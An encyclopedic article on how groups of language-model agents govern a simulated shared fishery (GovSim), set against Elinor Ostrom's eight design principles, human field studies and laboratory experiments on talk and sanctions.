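# Self-governance among language-model agents and Ostrom's design principles for shared resources

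## Shared resources, Ostrom's eight principles and the simulated fishery

Self-governance among language-model agents is a young area of research. Computer scientists put groups of AI programs in charge of a simulated shared resource, usually a fishery, and observe whether the group sustains it. The agents can usually talk to one another, and in some experiments they can also punish, vote or write laws. Much of the vocabulary comes from Elinor Ostrom (1933–2012), an American political scientist who studied how real communities manage pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation canals. She shared the 2009 Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences for her work on the governance of the commons. Ostrom found that communities that had kept such resources productive for generations tended to share eight institutional features. Since 2024 researchers have looked for similar institutions among AI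 programs, and a major difficulty is telling whether the programs created an institution or the experimenter supplied it.

### Common-pool resources and Hardin's argument

Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) defines a common-pool resource as a natural or man-made system large enough that keeping people out is costly, though not impossible. Examples include fishing grounds, groundwater basins, grazing land, irrigation canals, bridges and mainframe computers. It is also hard to keep people from using public goods such as weather forecasts, but using a forecast doesn't leave less of it for others, as catching a fish does. Ostrom therefore distinguishes the stock (the fish in the lake) from the flow of units that users withdraw (the tons they land). A renewable stock lasts as long as users do not, on average, withdraw more than it replaces.

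The ecologist Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that people who share a resource will overuse it. As Garrido-Merchán (2026) summarizes the argument in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, a herder who adds an animal to a shared pasture keeps the whole benefit but bears only a fraction of the damage, so every herder keeps adding animals until the pasture fails. Hardin concluded that the herders could not solve this problem by themselves and that someone outside the group had to impose a solution.

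Ostrom's main objection was that Hardin had described a pasture with no members and no rules, which economists call open access, and had mistaken it for shared ownership in general. Zhou and Ianchenko (2026) report in *Addressing Negative Commons Governance with Positive Commons Principles* that Hardin narrowed his claim to the "unmanaged commons" in 1998.

The problem is still hard despite this objection, because a rule that limits grazing benefits every herder, including those who did not help make or enforce it. In a chapter for *Property Rights and Land Policies*, edited by Ingram and Hong (2009), Ostrom called making rules a second-level dilemma and securing compliance a third-level one. Benefiting from enforcement while leaving the work to others is called second-order free-riding. If Hardin's herders cannot restrain their own herds, it is hard to see why they would pay for a patrol.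 Some real communities do, although conventional theory predicted that they would not.

### The eight design principles

Ostrom first looked for particular rules that the long-lived communities had in common but found none. Japanese villages assigned rights to households, Swiss villages to individual citizens, and Spanish irrigation districts to plots of land. She found regularities only at a more general level and called them design principles. The examples below come from her 1990 book.

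1. Clear boundaries. Users know where the resource ends and who may draw on it. In the Swiss village of Törbel, articles signed in 1483 barred outsiders who bought land there from acquiring any right to the communal mountain pasture.

2. Rules that fit the place, with benefits in proportion to contributions. In a federation of nine Philippine irrigation associations, the three that supply 48 percent of the labor and materials receive 55 percent of the water, while the three that supply 22 percent receive 20 percent.

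3. Collective choice. Most of the people who live under the harvesting rules can take part in changing them. All citizens of Törbel vote on the village statutes.

4. Monitoring. Those who check the harvests and the condition of the resource are users themselves, or answer to the users. On the canals of Valencia, in Spain, the farmer whose turn comes next waits nearby and watches the farmer ahead, and both keep an eye on the ditch-riders whom the farmers pay to patrol.

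5. Graduated sanctions. A first or minor offense costs little, and penalties grow with seriousness and repetition. In Japanese mountain villages, a guard might let an occasional offender off for some cash and sake; at the other extreme, the village could banish a household.

6. Quick and cheap ways to settle disputes. Valencia's water court meets on Thursday mornings outside the cathedral, hears cases without lawyers and decides them on the spot.

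7. Recognition of the right to organize. Outside authorities do not challenge the users' right to make their own rules. Swiss villages, cantons and the federal state accept the associations that run the alpine pastures as legitimate.

8. Nested organization, for resources that belong to larger systems. Small units handle local matters and larger ones handle what the units share. Each Philippine association manages its own finances and internal affairs, while the federation's board decides when to rebuild the common dam.

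Ostrom explained how these features support one another. Users promise to follow the rules so long as most of the others do. Each user therefore needs to know what the others are doing, so monitoring benefits the person who does it as well as the group. Well-chosen rules can make monitoring take almost no extra effort, as in Valencia, where a farmer waiting for water has a strong reason to keep track of the time. A small first fine then shows the offender that somebody noticed, and shows everyone else that cheats get caught, without driving out a neighbor who has had a bad year. A large fine in the same case might only cause resentment. Boundaries matter too, but Ostrom made clear that limiting who can use a resource is not enough, since a fixed number of insiders can still destroy it.

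In 1990 Ostrom called the list speculative and did not claim that the principles were necessary for success. Evidence from the field and the laboratory has accumulated since then and needs separate treatment. She derived the principles from arrangements that farmers and fishers had already made, and did not think they had worked from any such list. A researcher who writes the principles into a simulation starts with the list instead, which is a legitimate but different experiment.

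### Rules about fishing and rules about rules

Ostrom counted something as a rule only if most of the people it affects know about it and expect others to monitor and penalize violations. On this view, an institution is a set of rules that people actually use and enforce, whatever the written law may be. This standard is useful for groups of agents because it excludes a resolution that every agent supports but none monitors.

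Ostrom also sorted rules into three levels:

- Operational rules govern day-to-day use: when, where and how much a person may take, who watches, and what happens to offenders. In Valencia, a farmer may take as much water as the crops need when the turn comes round, but may not waste it, and a farmer who fails to open the gate in time loses the turn.
- Collective-choice rules settle who makes the operational rules and by what procedure. The farmers on each Valencian canal elect an executive and a committee, who decide such things as when to shut the canal for maintenance.
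- Constitutional rules settle who is eligible to take part and how the decision-making system itself is set up or changed. When 84 irrigators met in a monastery in 1435 to approve regulations for two of the canals, the clauses on which officials to elect, and how, belonged to this level. (The same document also contained plenty of operational rules, including the fines.)

In a fishery, "nobody takes more than 10 tons" is an operational rule. "A majority sets the limit each month" is a collective-choice rule. "Only people who have been members for at least a year may vote, and they must all agree to replace majority voting" is a constitutional rule.

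Deeper rules are usually harder to change, which lets people plan around them. Self-governing communities move between levels as needed. They can change a catch limit that fails, or change how their meeting sets limits if it keeps setting bad ones. People without that authority are, in Ostrom's phrase, "stuck in a single-tier world" and can only choose a strategy within rules that somebody else wrote. One of the main differences between the simulations is how many levels of rules the agents can change, which experimenters do not always state.

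### Language-model agents

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of writing to produce text in response to text. A language-model agent is a program built around such a model. At each step, the program gives the model a written description of the situation and a text record of what has happened so far, which serves as the agent's memory, and prompts it for a decision. The program then carries out the decision in the simulated world and stores the outcome for the next step. The decision may be as simple as a number of fish.

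Most of the experiments with shared resources build on GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation), which Piatti, Jin and colleagues introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). Every agent in GovSim receives identical instructions explaining how the resource behaves. The designers worded these instructions to avoid nudging the model toward cooperation or greed, which matters because a model's behavior can depend heavily on phrasing. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes the usual group as five agents, each running its own instance of the same model. The agents are therefore more alike than the people in any village. They share skills and blind spots, so if one miscalculates how fast fish breed, there is a fair chance that the others will too.

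### The fishery game

Five agents share a lake that can hold at most 100 units of fish (tons, in the original). A run lasts up to 12 months, and each month goes as follows:

1. Each agent privately decides how many units to catch. No agent knows what the others have chosen.
2. The program carries out all the catches at once and then publishes what each agent took.
3. The agents talk freely, in ordinary language.
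4. The fish that remain double in number, up to the cap of 100.

If the stock falls below 5 units, the fishery collapses for good and nobody can catch anything more. Written as a formula, where S is the stock at the start of a month, the next month begins with

S(next) = min(100, 2 × (S − total catch)).

Piatti and colleagues define the sustainability threshold as the largest total catch that leaves next month's stock no smaller than this month's. With a doubling stock, that means 2 × (S − catch) must be at least S, so the threshold is always half of what is in the lake. From a full lake the group can take 50 units, or 10 per agent, and do so forever. Anything beyond that eats into the stock:

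| Catch per agent from a full lake | Total catch | Fish left | Stock next month | Sustainable catch per agent next month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 10 |
| 12 | 60 | 40 | 80 | 8 |
| 15 | 75 | 25 | 50 | 5 |
| 18 | 90 | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| 20 | 100 | 0 | collapse | 0 |

In the row for 15 units each, the 25 fish left in the lake grow back only to 50. If the agents all try to take 15 again, they need 75 units from a lake that holds 50, and the fishery collapses in its second month. They can prevent this by dropping to 5 each, which keeps the stock at 50 indefinitely but gives them half the catch they could have had. They can also stop fishing for a month to let the lake refill, but each agent will then have caught 15 units in two months instead of the 20 it would have caught by taking 10 a month. Overfishing therefore leaves even a purely selfish group worse off, as long as the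 group acts together and looks more than a month ahead.

As in Hardin's pasture, an agent that takes more than its share gains at the others' expense. Suppose that four agents catch 10 units each and the fifth catches 20. The remaining 40 fish grow to 80, and the group must then limit itself to 30 units, or 6 each, to refill the lake. Over the two months the greedy agent catches 26 units and each of the others catches 16. The group catches 90 units instead of 100, with the greedy agent gaining 6 and each of the other four losing 4.

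In the basic game, the other four have few ways to respond. They can complain, persuade or bargain during the discussion, or they can overfish too and collapse the stock. The program offers no way to fine an agent, exclude it or bind it to a quota. It does publish every catch automatically, which gives the agents a kind of information that Ostrom's villagers often had to post guards to obtain. Group membership is also settled before the first month. A group can therefore succeed with far fewer institutions than a real fishery would need.

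GovSim also includes a pasture, where sheep eat grass, and a river that factory owners pollute. Both use the same arithmetic as the fishery.

Several measures from GovSim recur in later work. Survival time is the number of months before collapse, and the survival rate is the share of runs that reach month 12. Efficiency is the group's total catch as a percentage of 600 units (50 units a month for 12 months), capped at 100 percent. A group that empties a full lake in the first month catches 100 units and scores about 17 percent. Piatti and colleagues also report how equally the agents shared the catch, because a lake can survive for a year while one agent takes nearly all the fish.

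Researchers still use the game, with alterations. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) keeps the 12-month limit and runs the game with groups of three as well as five. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, keeps five agents and the doubling stock, but requires each agent to obtain 7 units a round from its catch or savings or drop out permanently. In the harsher versions, the lake's capacity can also shrink. Scores from different versions are therefore not directly comparable, even when the scores have the same name.

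### Four ways an institution can get into a simulation

Writers in this field often call the cooperation or institutions they observe "emergent". The word is too broad, because it can describe both a rule that agents worked out among themselves in conversation and good behavior under a rule that the experimenter programmed in advance. Four terms distinguish these cases.

An institution is imposed when the experimenter fixes it for the agents. In the original fishery, all agents have the same role and the same right to fish. SovSim, the simulation in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), gives one agent a formal right to seize everything left in the shared pool. The agents may respond to this ruler in ways nobody planned, but the ruler's role is still imposed because the experimenter created it.

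A governance arrangement is offered when the experimenter designs it and the agents decide whether or how to use it. An experimenter might let each agent choose before every round between a group that lets members fine one another and one that doesn't. Elections can come close to this type. Rehm describes an experiment in which Faulkner and colleagues added votes for a leader to the GovSim fishery. The leader steers the agenda and the discussion, while each agent still decides its own catch. The agents choose the leader, but the researchers introduced the role.

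In an authored institution, the agents write the content themselves through an interface that the experimenter supplies. In Rehm's simulation, agents propose laws as short computer programs. Software tests each proposal on a copy of the simulated world, the agents vote, and a law that wins a majority stays in force in later rounds. The laws can change catch limits, penalties, savings, a common treasury and who remains a member. Nobody tells the agents which law to pass, but they can largely infer what laws are for from the list of things a law may change.

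The last type, spontaneous, applies when the agents create an institution without any such interface. The open discussion in the basic fishery makes this possible. The agents could agree on a limit of 10 units, check the published catches against it, and rebuke or stop cooperating with anyone who exceeded it. If they kept this up month after month, they would have built a simple institution. An agreed limit alone would not meet Ostrom's definition of a rule, because the agents would also have to expect someone to act on violations.

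A single experiment can combine several of these origins, usually at different levels of rules. In Rehm's simulation, the catch limits are authored, but the majority-vote requirement and the restrictions on what laws can do are imposed. The agents have real power over operational rules and very little over constitutional ones. In the basic fishery, a spontaneous catch limit would depend on an imposed system of perfect information about catches. A claim that a group of agents "governs itself" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which rules the agents made and which were already in place.

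## What human field studies and experiments found

Human behavior provides a baseline for judging how well a group of agents governs itself. The evidence comes from villages that have shared pasture, forest or water for centuries, and from laboratory games in which paid volunteers share an artificial resource for about an hour. Both show that people can often restrain themselves without an outside ruler. It is less clear how much of this restraint is due to punishment.

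### How Ostrom compared commons

For *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom relied mainly on other scholars' detailed studies of particular places and asked the same questions about each. As lasting cases, she chose those in which the users had devised, applied and monitored their own rules, and both the resource and the institution had survived for a long time. The youngest of these institutions were more than 100 years old and the oldest more than 1,000.

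Ostrom first asked how large the resource was, how clear its edges were and how predictable its yield was. She then asked how many users there were, how heavily they relied on the resource and whether they wanted roughly the same things. Finally, she asked how each rule changed the incentives of a person living under it. She applied the same framework to a set of failures, in which the resource had deteriorated, users had competed away most of its value, or disagreements had ended in violence. The failures matter because a feature equally common in failed and lasting commons cannot explain why some last.

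Fines in the cases that lasted were low, rarely more than a small fraction of what an offender stood to gain. A Spanish farmer who stole water in a dry season, for example, might save an entire crop. Most people complied anyway, so fear of fines cannot fully explain their compliance.

The rules also changed over time. Ostrom called an institution robust if its users changed the rules through a procedure they had already agreed on. When labor became more expensive in Switzerland, villages that required a unanimous vote adjusted their common-property rules more slowly than other villages. A group of agents that keeps one catch limit for 12 uneventful months would meet only part of Ostrom's standard.

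### Guards on the mountain

The political scientist Margaret McKean studied three Japanese villages, Hirano, Nagaike and Yamanoka, whose households gathered timber, thatch, animal fodder and firewood from common land on the mountainside. The land was off limits except on days the village headman announced. Guards did not have to measure harvests, because anyone on the land on any other day was breaking the rules.

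The harvest was also easy to watch, so neighbors would notice anyone who started early or took extra. In one village, each household sent one adult to cut winter fodder. The cutters waited for the temple bell, lined up and advanced across the slope together, swinging their sickles in step so that nobody got hurt. Later they tied the dried grass into equal bundles and drew lots for them.

Most of the villages hired "detectives", who patrolled daily in pairs on horseback. In some villages this was one of the most prestigious jobs a young man could have, while in others all the eligible men took turns. One village had no detectives and let anyone report a violation.

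Detectives kept the cash and sake they took from casual offenders, which gave them a reason to look for violations. The village also confiscated the illegal harvest and the offender's tools and horse, and charged a further fine to return the tools and horse. The fine depended on how serious the offense was and how readily the offender made amends, and the written codes set higher penalties for repeat offenders.

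One former detective told McKean about finding thirty people on the closed mountain near Hirano, including the heads of some leading households. They were cutting poles for vegetable trellises because they thought the headman had set the opening day too late and they would lose their crop if they waited. The village fined them, but took the fine as a donation to the school instead of the usual sake. The villagers seem to have recognized the disagreement about the rule while still insisting that people could not ignore it. A simulation with a fixed table of penalties doesn't allow that kind of judgment.

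The Swiss village of Törbel pays for enforcement in a similar way. Since 1517 a villager has been allowed to send only as many cows to the summer pasture as he can feed over the winter, and the official who enforces this limit keeps half the fines. Counting the cows takes almost no extra work, because the village already counts them to divide up the cheese.

### How the principles fared in 77 other cases

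Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, checked the principles against research published in the twenty years since Ostrom's book. They scored 91 studies from 1 (highly unsupportive of the principles) to 5 (highly supportive), and the average was 3.73. Nine purely theoretical papers averaged only 2.33, which suggests that much of the criticism came from argument rather than fieldwork.

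The more informative part of the review covers 77 individual cases. For each case, the reviewers recorded whether the community had managed its resource successfully and whether each principle was present. They split three of the principles in two, because each had combined separate conditions:

| Principle | Present in successes | Present in failures | Strength of association (phi) |
|---|---|---|---|
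| 1A. Clear boundaries around the users | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 | 0.69 |
| 1B. Clear boundaries around the resource | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 | 0.31 |
| 2A. Rules that fit local conditions | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 | 0.74 |
| 2B. Benefits in proportion to contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 | 0.63 |
| 3. Collective choice | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 | 0.47 |
| 4A. Monitors are present | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 | 0.59 |
| 4B. Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 | 0.79 |
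| 5. Graduated sanctions | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 | 0.40 |
| 6. Cheap ways to settle disputes | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 | 0.43 |
| 7. Recognized right to organize | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 | 0.31 |
| 8. Nested organization | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 | 0.26 |

Phi is 0 when a principle has no association with success and 1 when the principle is present in every success and absent from every failure. The totals differ between rows because many authors did not mention every principle.

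Every principle was more common among successful communities, but some distinguished success from failure much better than others. Of 20 failed communities, 13 had a recognized right to organize and 13 had nested organization, but only one of nine failed communities had monitors who answered to the users. Whether a community had monitors at all was a weaker indicator of success. Two forests in Nepal suggest why. In Jylachitti, the households hired, paid and supervised the guards. In Dhulikhel, the local authorities paid the guards, the users did not supervise them, and people were beginning to take too much wood.

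Graduated sanctions did only moderately well, partly because communities may not apply a rule they have on paper. Three forest communities in Maharashtra, India, all had formal graduated penalties, but only the successful one applied them strictly.

In their final list, Cox and colleagues kept the splits in the first two principles and changed the split in the monitoring principle. Principle 4A now covers monitoring the users, and 4B covers monitoring the resource. In both, the monitors answer to the users. The two are separate because a village can count every fish its boats land without knowing how many are left in the lake. The finer list is useful for simulations, where the program may report the catches, the stock, both or neither.

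Some of these numbers are small; only 22 cases, for instance, had enough information to test proportional benefits. The reviewers also relied on the original authors' judgments of what had happened, and not every case was independently coded by two people. All three reviewers worked at Indiana University, home of the research workshop where colleagues had built the database behind Ostrom's book, and Ostrom commented on their manuscript. These limitations don't invalidate the results, but they are a reason to be cautious about small differences between rows.

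### Are the principles causes?

Successful commons can share a feature that did not cause their success. Cox and colleagues give an example from India, where Agrawal and Chhatre (2006) compared 95 community forests and found that those with a guard were in worse condition. They attributed this to villagers hiring guards when the forest was already in trouble. Success can also produce institutions, if a thriving resource gives a community the money and patience to run elaborate ones.

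A third factor may also produce both the institutions and the success. Singleton and Taylor (1992) argued that Ostrom's successful cases were all communities of people who were vulnerable to one another, and that this explained why they could create and maintain good institutions. Frances Cleaver's work in Zimbabwe suggests something similar. Villagers there preferred negotiating a consensus to imposing penalties. The village that managed its water best was also good at farming and known for its lively social events, so it is unclear whether a schedule of fines would have helped.

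Another objection is that an aid agency or government that installs all eight features in every village may override the local arrangements it should respect under the second principle.

Ostrom had answers to much of this, though they do not amount to proof. She studied failures as well as survivors, and she argued that the features work by changing people's incentives, rather than resting her case on a count of them. Valencian farmers, for example, watch one another while they wait for water. She never claimed that the institutions were optimal, and she acknowledged that she had few cases. Later she called for research that would "identify combinations of variables" that matter in different settings. Cox and colleagues similarly read the principles as raising the odds of success without guaranteeing it, and they leave open whether the principles apply to much larger systems.

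This is a reasonable defense of the list as a guide to what to look for, but it does not show how much any one principle contributes. Measuring that requires changing one feature while holding the others constant, which is very difficult in a real village.

### Talk and fines in the laboratory

In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) used a game to test the effects of communication and fines. Some groups could talk, either once or repeatedly. Others could fine one another but not talk, and some had one discussion followed by repeated chances to fine. The title comes from Thomas Hobbes, who thought promises were mere words without a sword to enforce them.

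*Common-Pool Resources and Institutions* (Ostrom 2002) describes the game and its results, drawing on the fuller account Ostrom published with Gardner and Walker in 1994. Eight people each receive either 10 or 25 tokens per round. They can put each token into an outside activity that pays a fixed amount, like a wage, or into a shared pool whose return per token falls as people invest more. The group earns the most when it puts a total of 36 tokens in the pool.

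Algebra shows why groups overshoot. If *X* is the total in the pool, the group's gain over the outside wage is proportional to *X*(72 − *X*), which peaks at 36. An individual who puts in *x* tokens gains *x*(72 − *X*). Suppose the other seven people put in 8 tokens each, or 56 in total. The eighth person then gains *x*(16 − *x*), which is largest when *x* is 8. Nobody can do better by changing only their own contribution, so 8 tokens each is a Nash equilibrium. It puts 64 tokens in the pool and gives the group 39 percent of the best possible gain.

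The same formula shows why the size of the endowment matters. When the group invests the ideal 36 tokens, each person puts in 4.5 on average and gains 162 in these units. Someone who breaks the agreement by investing 10 tokens gains 305. With an endowment of 25 tokens, that person could invest 20 and gain 410. Ostrom compares the two endowments to farmers with handsaws and farmers with chain saws.

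Without talk or fines, groups with 10 tokens each achieved 34 percent of the best possible gain and groups with 25 tokens achieved 21 percent. Talking before every round raised the 10-token groups to 99 percent. Even when people first had to chip in to pay for the right to talk, groups averaged about 80 percent. The results for 25 tokens were more varied:

| Groups with 25 tokens per person | Share of best possible gain | Share after the cost of fining |
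|---|---|---|
| No talk, no fines | 21% | n/a |
| One discussion | 55% | n/a |
| Discussion before every round | 73% | n/a |
| Fines imposed by the experimenter, no talk | 37% | 9% |
| One discussion, fines imposed by the experimenter | 85% | 67% |
| Discussion, then a vote in favor of fines | 93% | 90% |

In standard game theory, talk that nobody can enforce should have little effect, so the effect of discussion needs explaining. Discussion evidently did more than help people find the best total, because when Moir (1995) told subjects that total, their behavior changed for only one round. People also made promises, saw that most of the others kept them, and scolded the group when the results showed that somebody had cheated, though they could not tell who.

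Fines on their own left groups worse off than no fines once the costs were counted. Subjects had to pay a fee each time they fined someone. Theory predicted that they would leave this expense to others, which is called second-order free-riding, but they fined too much. Ostrom suspected that people got some personal satisfaction from fining those who overinvested, or those they thought had fined them.

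The groups that voted for fines did best, and their members broke their agreements only 4 percent of the time. This is the closest the experiment comes to testing collective choice, but the groups that voted yes had in effect selected themselves and may have been more cooperative to begin with. They were also voting on a system of fines offered to them rather than devising their own. Groups with fines could see what each numbered participant had invested, while groups that only talked could not, so the experiment changed both monitoring and sanctions.

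It also differs from the simulated fishery in that the pool resets every round, so overuse reduces payoffs but never destroys the resource.

### Moving to a group that punishes

People can sometimes choose which institution to live under. Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach studied this choice in an experiment published in *Science* in 2006. Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues repeated it in seven European laboratories and reported the original figures alongside their own in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (2023).

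Twelve people played for 30 rounds. At the start of each round, every player chose between a group that allowed sanctions and one that did not, and then decided how many of 20 tokens to put into a common project. The experimenters multiplied each group's total by 1.6 and divided it equally among that group's members. Everyone then received another 20 tokens. In the sanctioning group, a player could spend one of these to add one token to another member's earnings or take away three.

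A person who contributes a token to a project with 12 members gets back only about 0.13 tokens, so a selfish player contributes nothing. Each player ends the round with 40 tokens if nobody contributes and 52 if everybody contributes everything.

Only 37 percent of the 84 original participants chose the sanctioning group in the first round, and they earned less than the others (39.2 tokens against 44.3). By the last round, 93 percent had joined it. They contributed 19.3 of their 20 tokens and earned 51.4, while the few who remained outside contributed 3.2 and earned 41.9. The final-round figures show six people still in the sanction-free group, although Gürerk and colleagues wrote that it had emptied completely.

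Under the payoff rule, if members contribute *c* tokens on average and nobody punishes, each earns 40 + 0.6*c*. Compared with that amount, the sanctioning group lost about 8.6 tokens per person to punishment in the first round and only 0.2 in the last, and the institution became profitable once members seldom had to punish.

In the replication, which had 1,008 participants, five of the seven laboratories, all but Oxford and Warsaw, met all the criteria that Lo Iacono and colleagues had set in advance. Only 64 percent of participants in Oxford ended up in the sanctioning group, and its members did not earn significantly more than the people outside it in either city. They contributed far more, but by the same formula, punishment in the last round cost about 6 tokens per person in Oxford and 5 in Warsaw, compared with less than 2 in each of the other laboratories. These players seem to have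 reached high cooperation but not the stage where punishment becomes rare.

The early reluctance to join did not replicate either. In all seven laboratories, more than half of the participants chose sanctions in the first round.

This experiment is only a partial test of Ostrom's ideas. Players contributed to a common project, whereas users of a fishery have to limit their catch. The software also reshuffled the list of players every round, so nobody could recognize a repeat offender and increase the penalty.

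Punishment without talk therefore raised earnings in this game but lowered them in Ostrom's. Cason and Gangadharan (2016), in *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, point to a likely reason. Most of the evidence for peer punishment came from linear games like this one, in which each contributed token always benefits the group by the same amount. They used a nonlinear game they considered more realistic and found that punishment did not improve cooperation or yields, whether or not people could also talk. Talk worked significantly better, and they concluded that groups did not need punishment.

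In a linear game, anyone who contributes less than everything is plainly holding back, but in a commons the best total is somewhere in the middle, and people may need to agree on fair shares before they can tell who deserves a fine. That would explain why talk matters so much. It is unclear whether fines add anything once people have talked, because Ostrom's groups gained from having both and Cason and Gangadharan's did not. Like the nonlinear games, the simulated fishery has a best total somewhere in the middle, so results from linear games are a weaker guide to what fines should do there.

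### Ostrom's principles as formal rules

Computer scientists had put Ostrom's principles into software well before language-model agents existed. Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis (2012) wrote several of them as formal rules for programmed agents and measured how long the resulting institutions lasted. In software, unlike in a village, a researcher can remove a single rule and run the same society again. In this study, the researchers imposed the institutions on the agents. Results with programmed agents also depend on how the agents are programmed to cheat, vote and respond to penalties. Language-model agents make those choices without a programmer specifying them, although their training and instructions still influence what they do.

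## What agents do when they can only talk

In the basic fishery game, agents can only catch fish and talk, so any institution that appears is spontaneous. This makes the game the strictest test of whether language-model agents can govern themselves. Most of the models in the first study failed, many before their agents had talked to each other. Newer models often keep the lake healthy for the whole year, but it is hard to show that their conversations are the reason.

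### The first GovSim results

Piatti and colleagues tested models from early 2024 and before, including OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude 3 models and open models from Meta, Mistral and Alibaba. These models are now several generations old, so their scores matter mainly as history. Each model played the fishery, the pasture and the polluted river five times. Only five models ever reached month 12:

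| Model | Fishery | Pasture | River | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 8 of 15 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 7 of 15 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 6 of 15 |
| Qwen-110B | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 15 |
| GPT-4 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 15 |

The three scenarios use the same arithmetic, so a group that understood the underlying problem should do about equally well in all of them. But Claude 3 Opus saved the pasture in four runs out of five and ruined the river in the first month of every run. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery is easier than the pasture because agents only have to think about fish, while the pasture involves both sheep and grass. That fits the overall pattern but doesn't explain why Opus did better with the pasture than with the fishery.

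Seven of the other models emptied the resource in the first month of every run. Agents make their first catch before their first discussion, so these runs show how a model acts before any conversation but provide no evidence on whether conversation can produce an institution.

Bad arithmetic was only part of the problem. Piatti and colleagues also gave each model sets of 150 questions outside the game. Meta's Llama-3-70B always correctly calculated the largest equal catch that would keep the fish stock steady, but when asked only how much it would catch, it chose a sustainable amount just 4 percent of the time. Across all the models, answers to this second question accounted for 92 percent of the variation in how long groups survived.

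The researchers added a one-sentence hint to each agent's memory, stating that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a certain number of units, and giving the number. They called this universalization, after the moral question "What if everybody does that?" The hint lengthened survival by four months on average, and Llama-3-70B went from no successful fishery runs to five out of five. Silverio and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, tried other versions of the hint and concluded that most of the improvement came from the number rather than the moral principle.

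People reacted differently in Moir's laboratory experiment, where learning the best total changed their behavior for only one round. The comparison is loose because the program repeated the hint to the agents every month. Still, it suggests that the early models often did not know what total to aim for, while people who knew it had trouble trusting one another to keep to it.

### Does conversation save the resource?

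To measure the value of talk, Piatti and colleagues removed the discussion for the four best models. Without it, the share of individual catches above the sustainable level rose by about 22 percentage points, and the agents divided the resource less equally. The effect on survival was much weaker. Groups without talk lasted about one month less on average, a difference small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.109). The averages also hide large differences between models and scenarios:

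| Average months survived | Fishery, with talk / without | Pasture, with talk / without | River, with talk / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.0 / 12.0 | 6.6 / 4.0 | 9.2 / 2.4 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 12.0 / 12.0 | 2.0 / 2.8 | 5.8 / 2.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 9.6 / 10.5 | 10.2 / 2.3 | 1.0 / 3.8 |
| Qwen-110B | 6.6 / 10.2 | 3.2 / 4.4 | 3.6 / 3.0 |

The resource lasted longer with talk in five of the 12 combinations, longer without it in five, and equally long in the other two. Some of these differences are probably noise, because each average comes from so few runs. Opus's result on the river must be at least partly noise, because its groups collapsed in the first month, before talk could have any effect.

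When GPT-4o agents fishing a shared lake could talk, fewer than 1 percent of their catches were too large, compared with 32 percent when they could not. Even so, every group lasted the full year. An oversized catch does no permanent damage to the lake if the group takes less afterward.

These results are much weaker than those from Ostrom's laboratory experiments, where regular discussion brought some groups close to the best possible gain. Conversation clearly made the agents more restrained, but the evidence that it saved resources from collapse is limited to a few models and scenarios.

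### What the agents agreed on

Piatti and colleagues found that agents agreed on quotas at or below the sustainable level in most of the conversations. In one example, the agents had just caught 49 tons from a full lake, one ton less than the sustainable maximum. An agent named John worried that this was too close and proposed a collective limit, and an agent named Kate suggested 40 tons. That limit would leave 60 tons of fish, more than enough to refill the lake, so the group would give up 10 tons a month for a safety margin. Caution can mean a much smaller catch than necessary. GPT-4o's fishery groups all survived, but they caught only 59 percent of what they could have.

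Some proposals involved more than a number. In a sample memory, one agent recalls another's suggestion of a fund for conserving the lake and dealing with emergencies. The game has no way to collect or spend such a fund, so the agents could only talk about it.

The game keeps no official record of an agreement either. After each discussion, the program prompts every agent to write down, from its own perspective, anything it should remember when planning. A quota therefore exists only as five separate notes, which may not match.

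Punishment almost never came up. Piatti and colleagues used GPT-4-turbo to sort the agents' statements into categories, and a team member who checked 100 statements agreed with 72 percent of the labels. Negotiation made up 54 percent of the statements, and sharing information or ideas made up 45 percent. The remaining 1 percent included both punishing others and making excuses for oneself.

Punishment was rare partly because well-behaved groups have little to punish. In the pasture, though, Qwen-110B's agents exceeded the sustainable level in 57 percent of their choices, and punishments and excuses together made up only 3 percent of what they said. But those groups lasted about three months on average, so they had little time to develop a response.

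### What changed with newer models

Later studies soon contradicted the original finding that only the largest models succeed. Curvo and colleagues, in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, confirmed the original fishery results for the models they retested, then tried newer ones. The open model DeepSeek-V3 survived all 12 months with 99.5 percent efficiency. van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, found that models trained to reason before answering outperformed general-purpose models of similar size. Silverio and colleagues obtained sustainable groups from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which is far smaller than the models that succeeded in 2024.

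Negotiation does not explain these successes. In the tests by Curvo and colleagues, groups running GPT-4-turbo caught the maximum possible amount without ever exceeding the sustainable level. They could do this only if every agent took 10 tons from the first month onward, before anyone had proposed a limit. Such a group may later agree on a 10-ton limit, but its members had each already settled on that amount independently. In general, groups collapsed when their first catch exceeded 70 percent of the lake and survived when it was below 50 percent.

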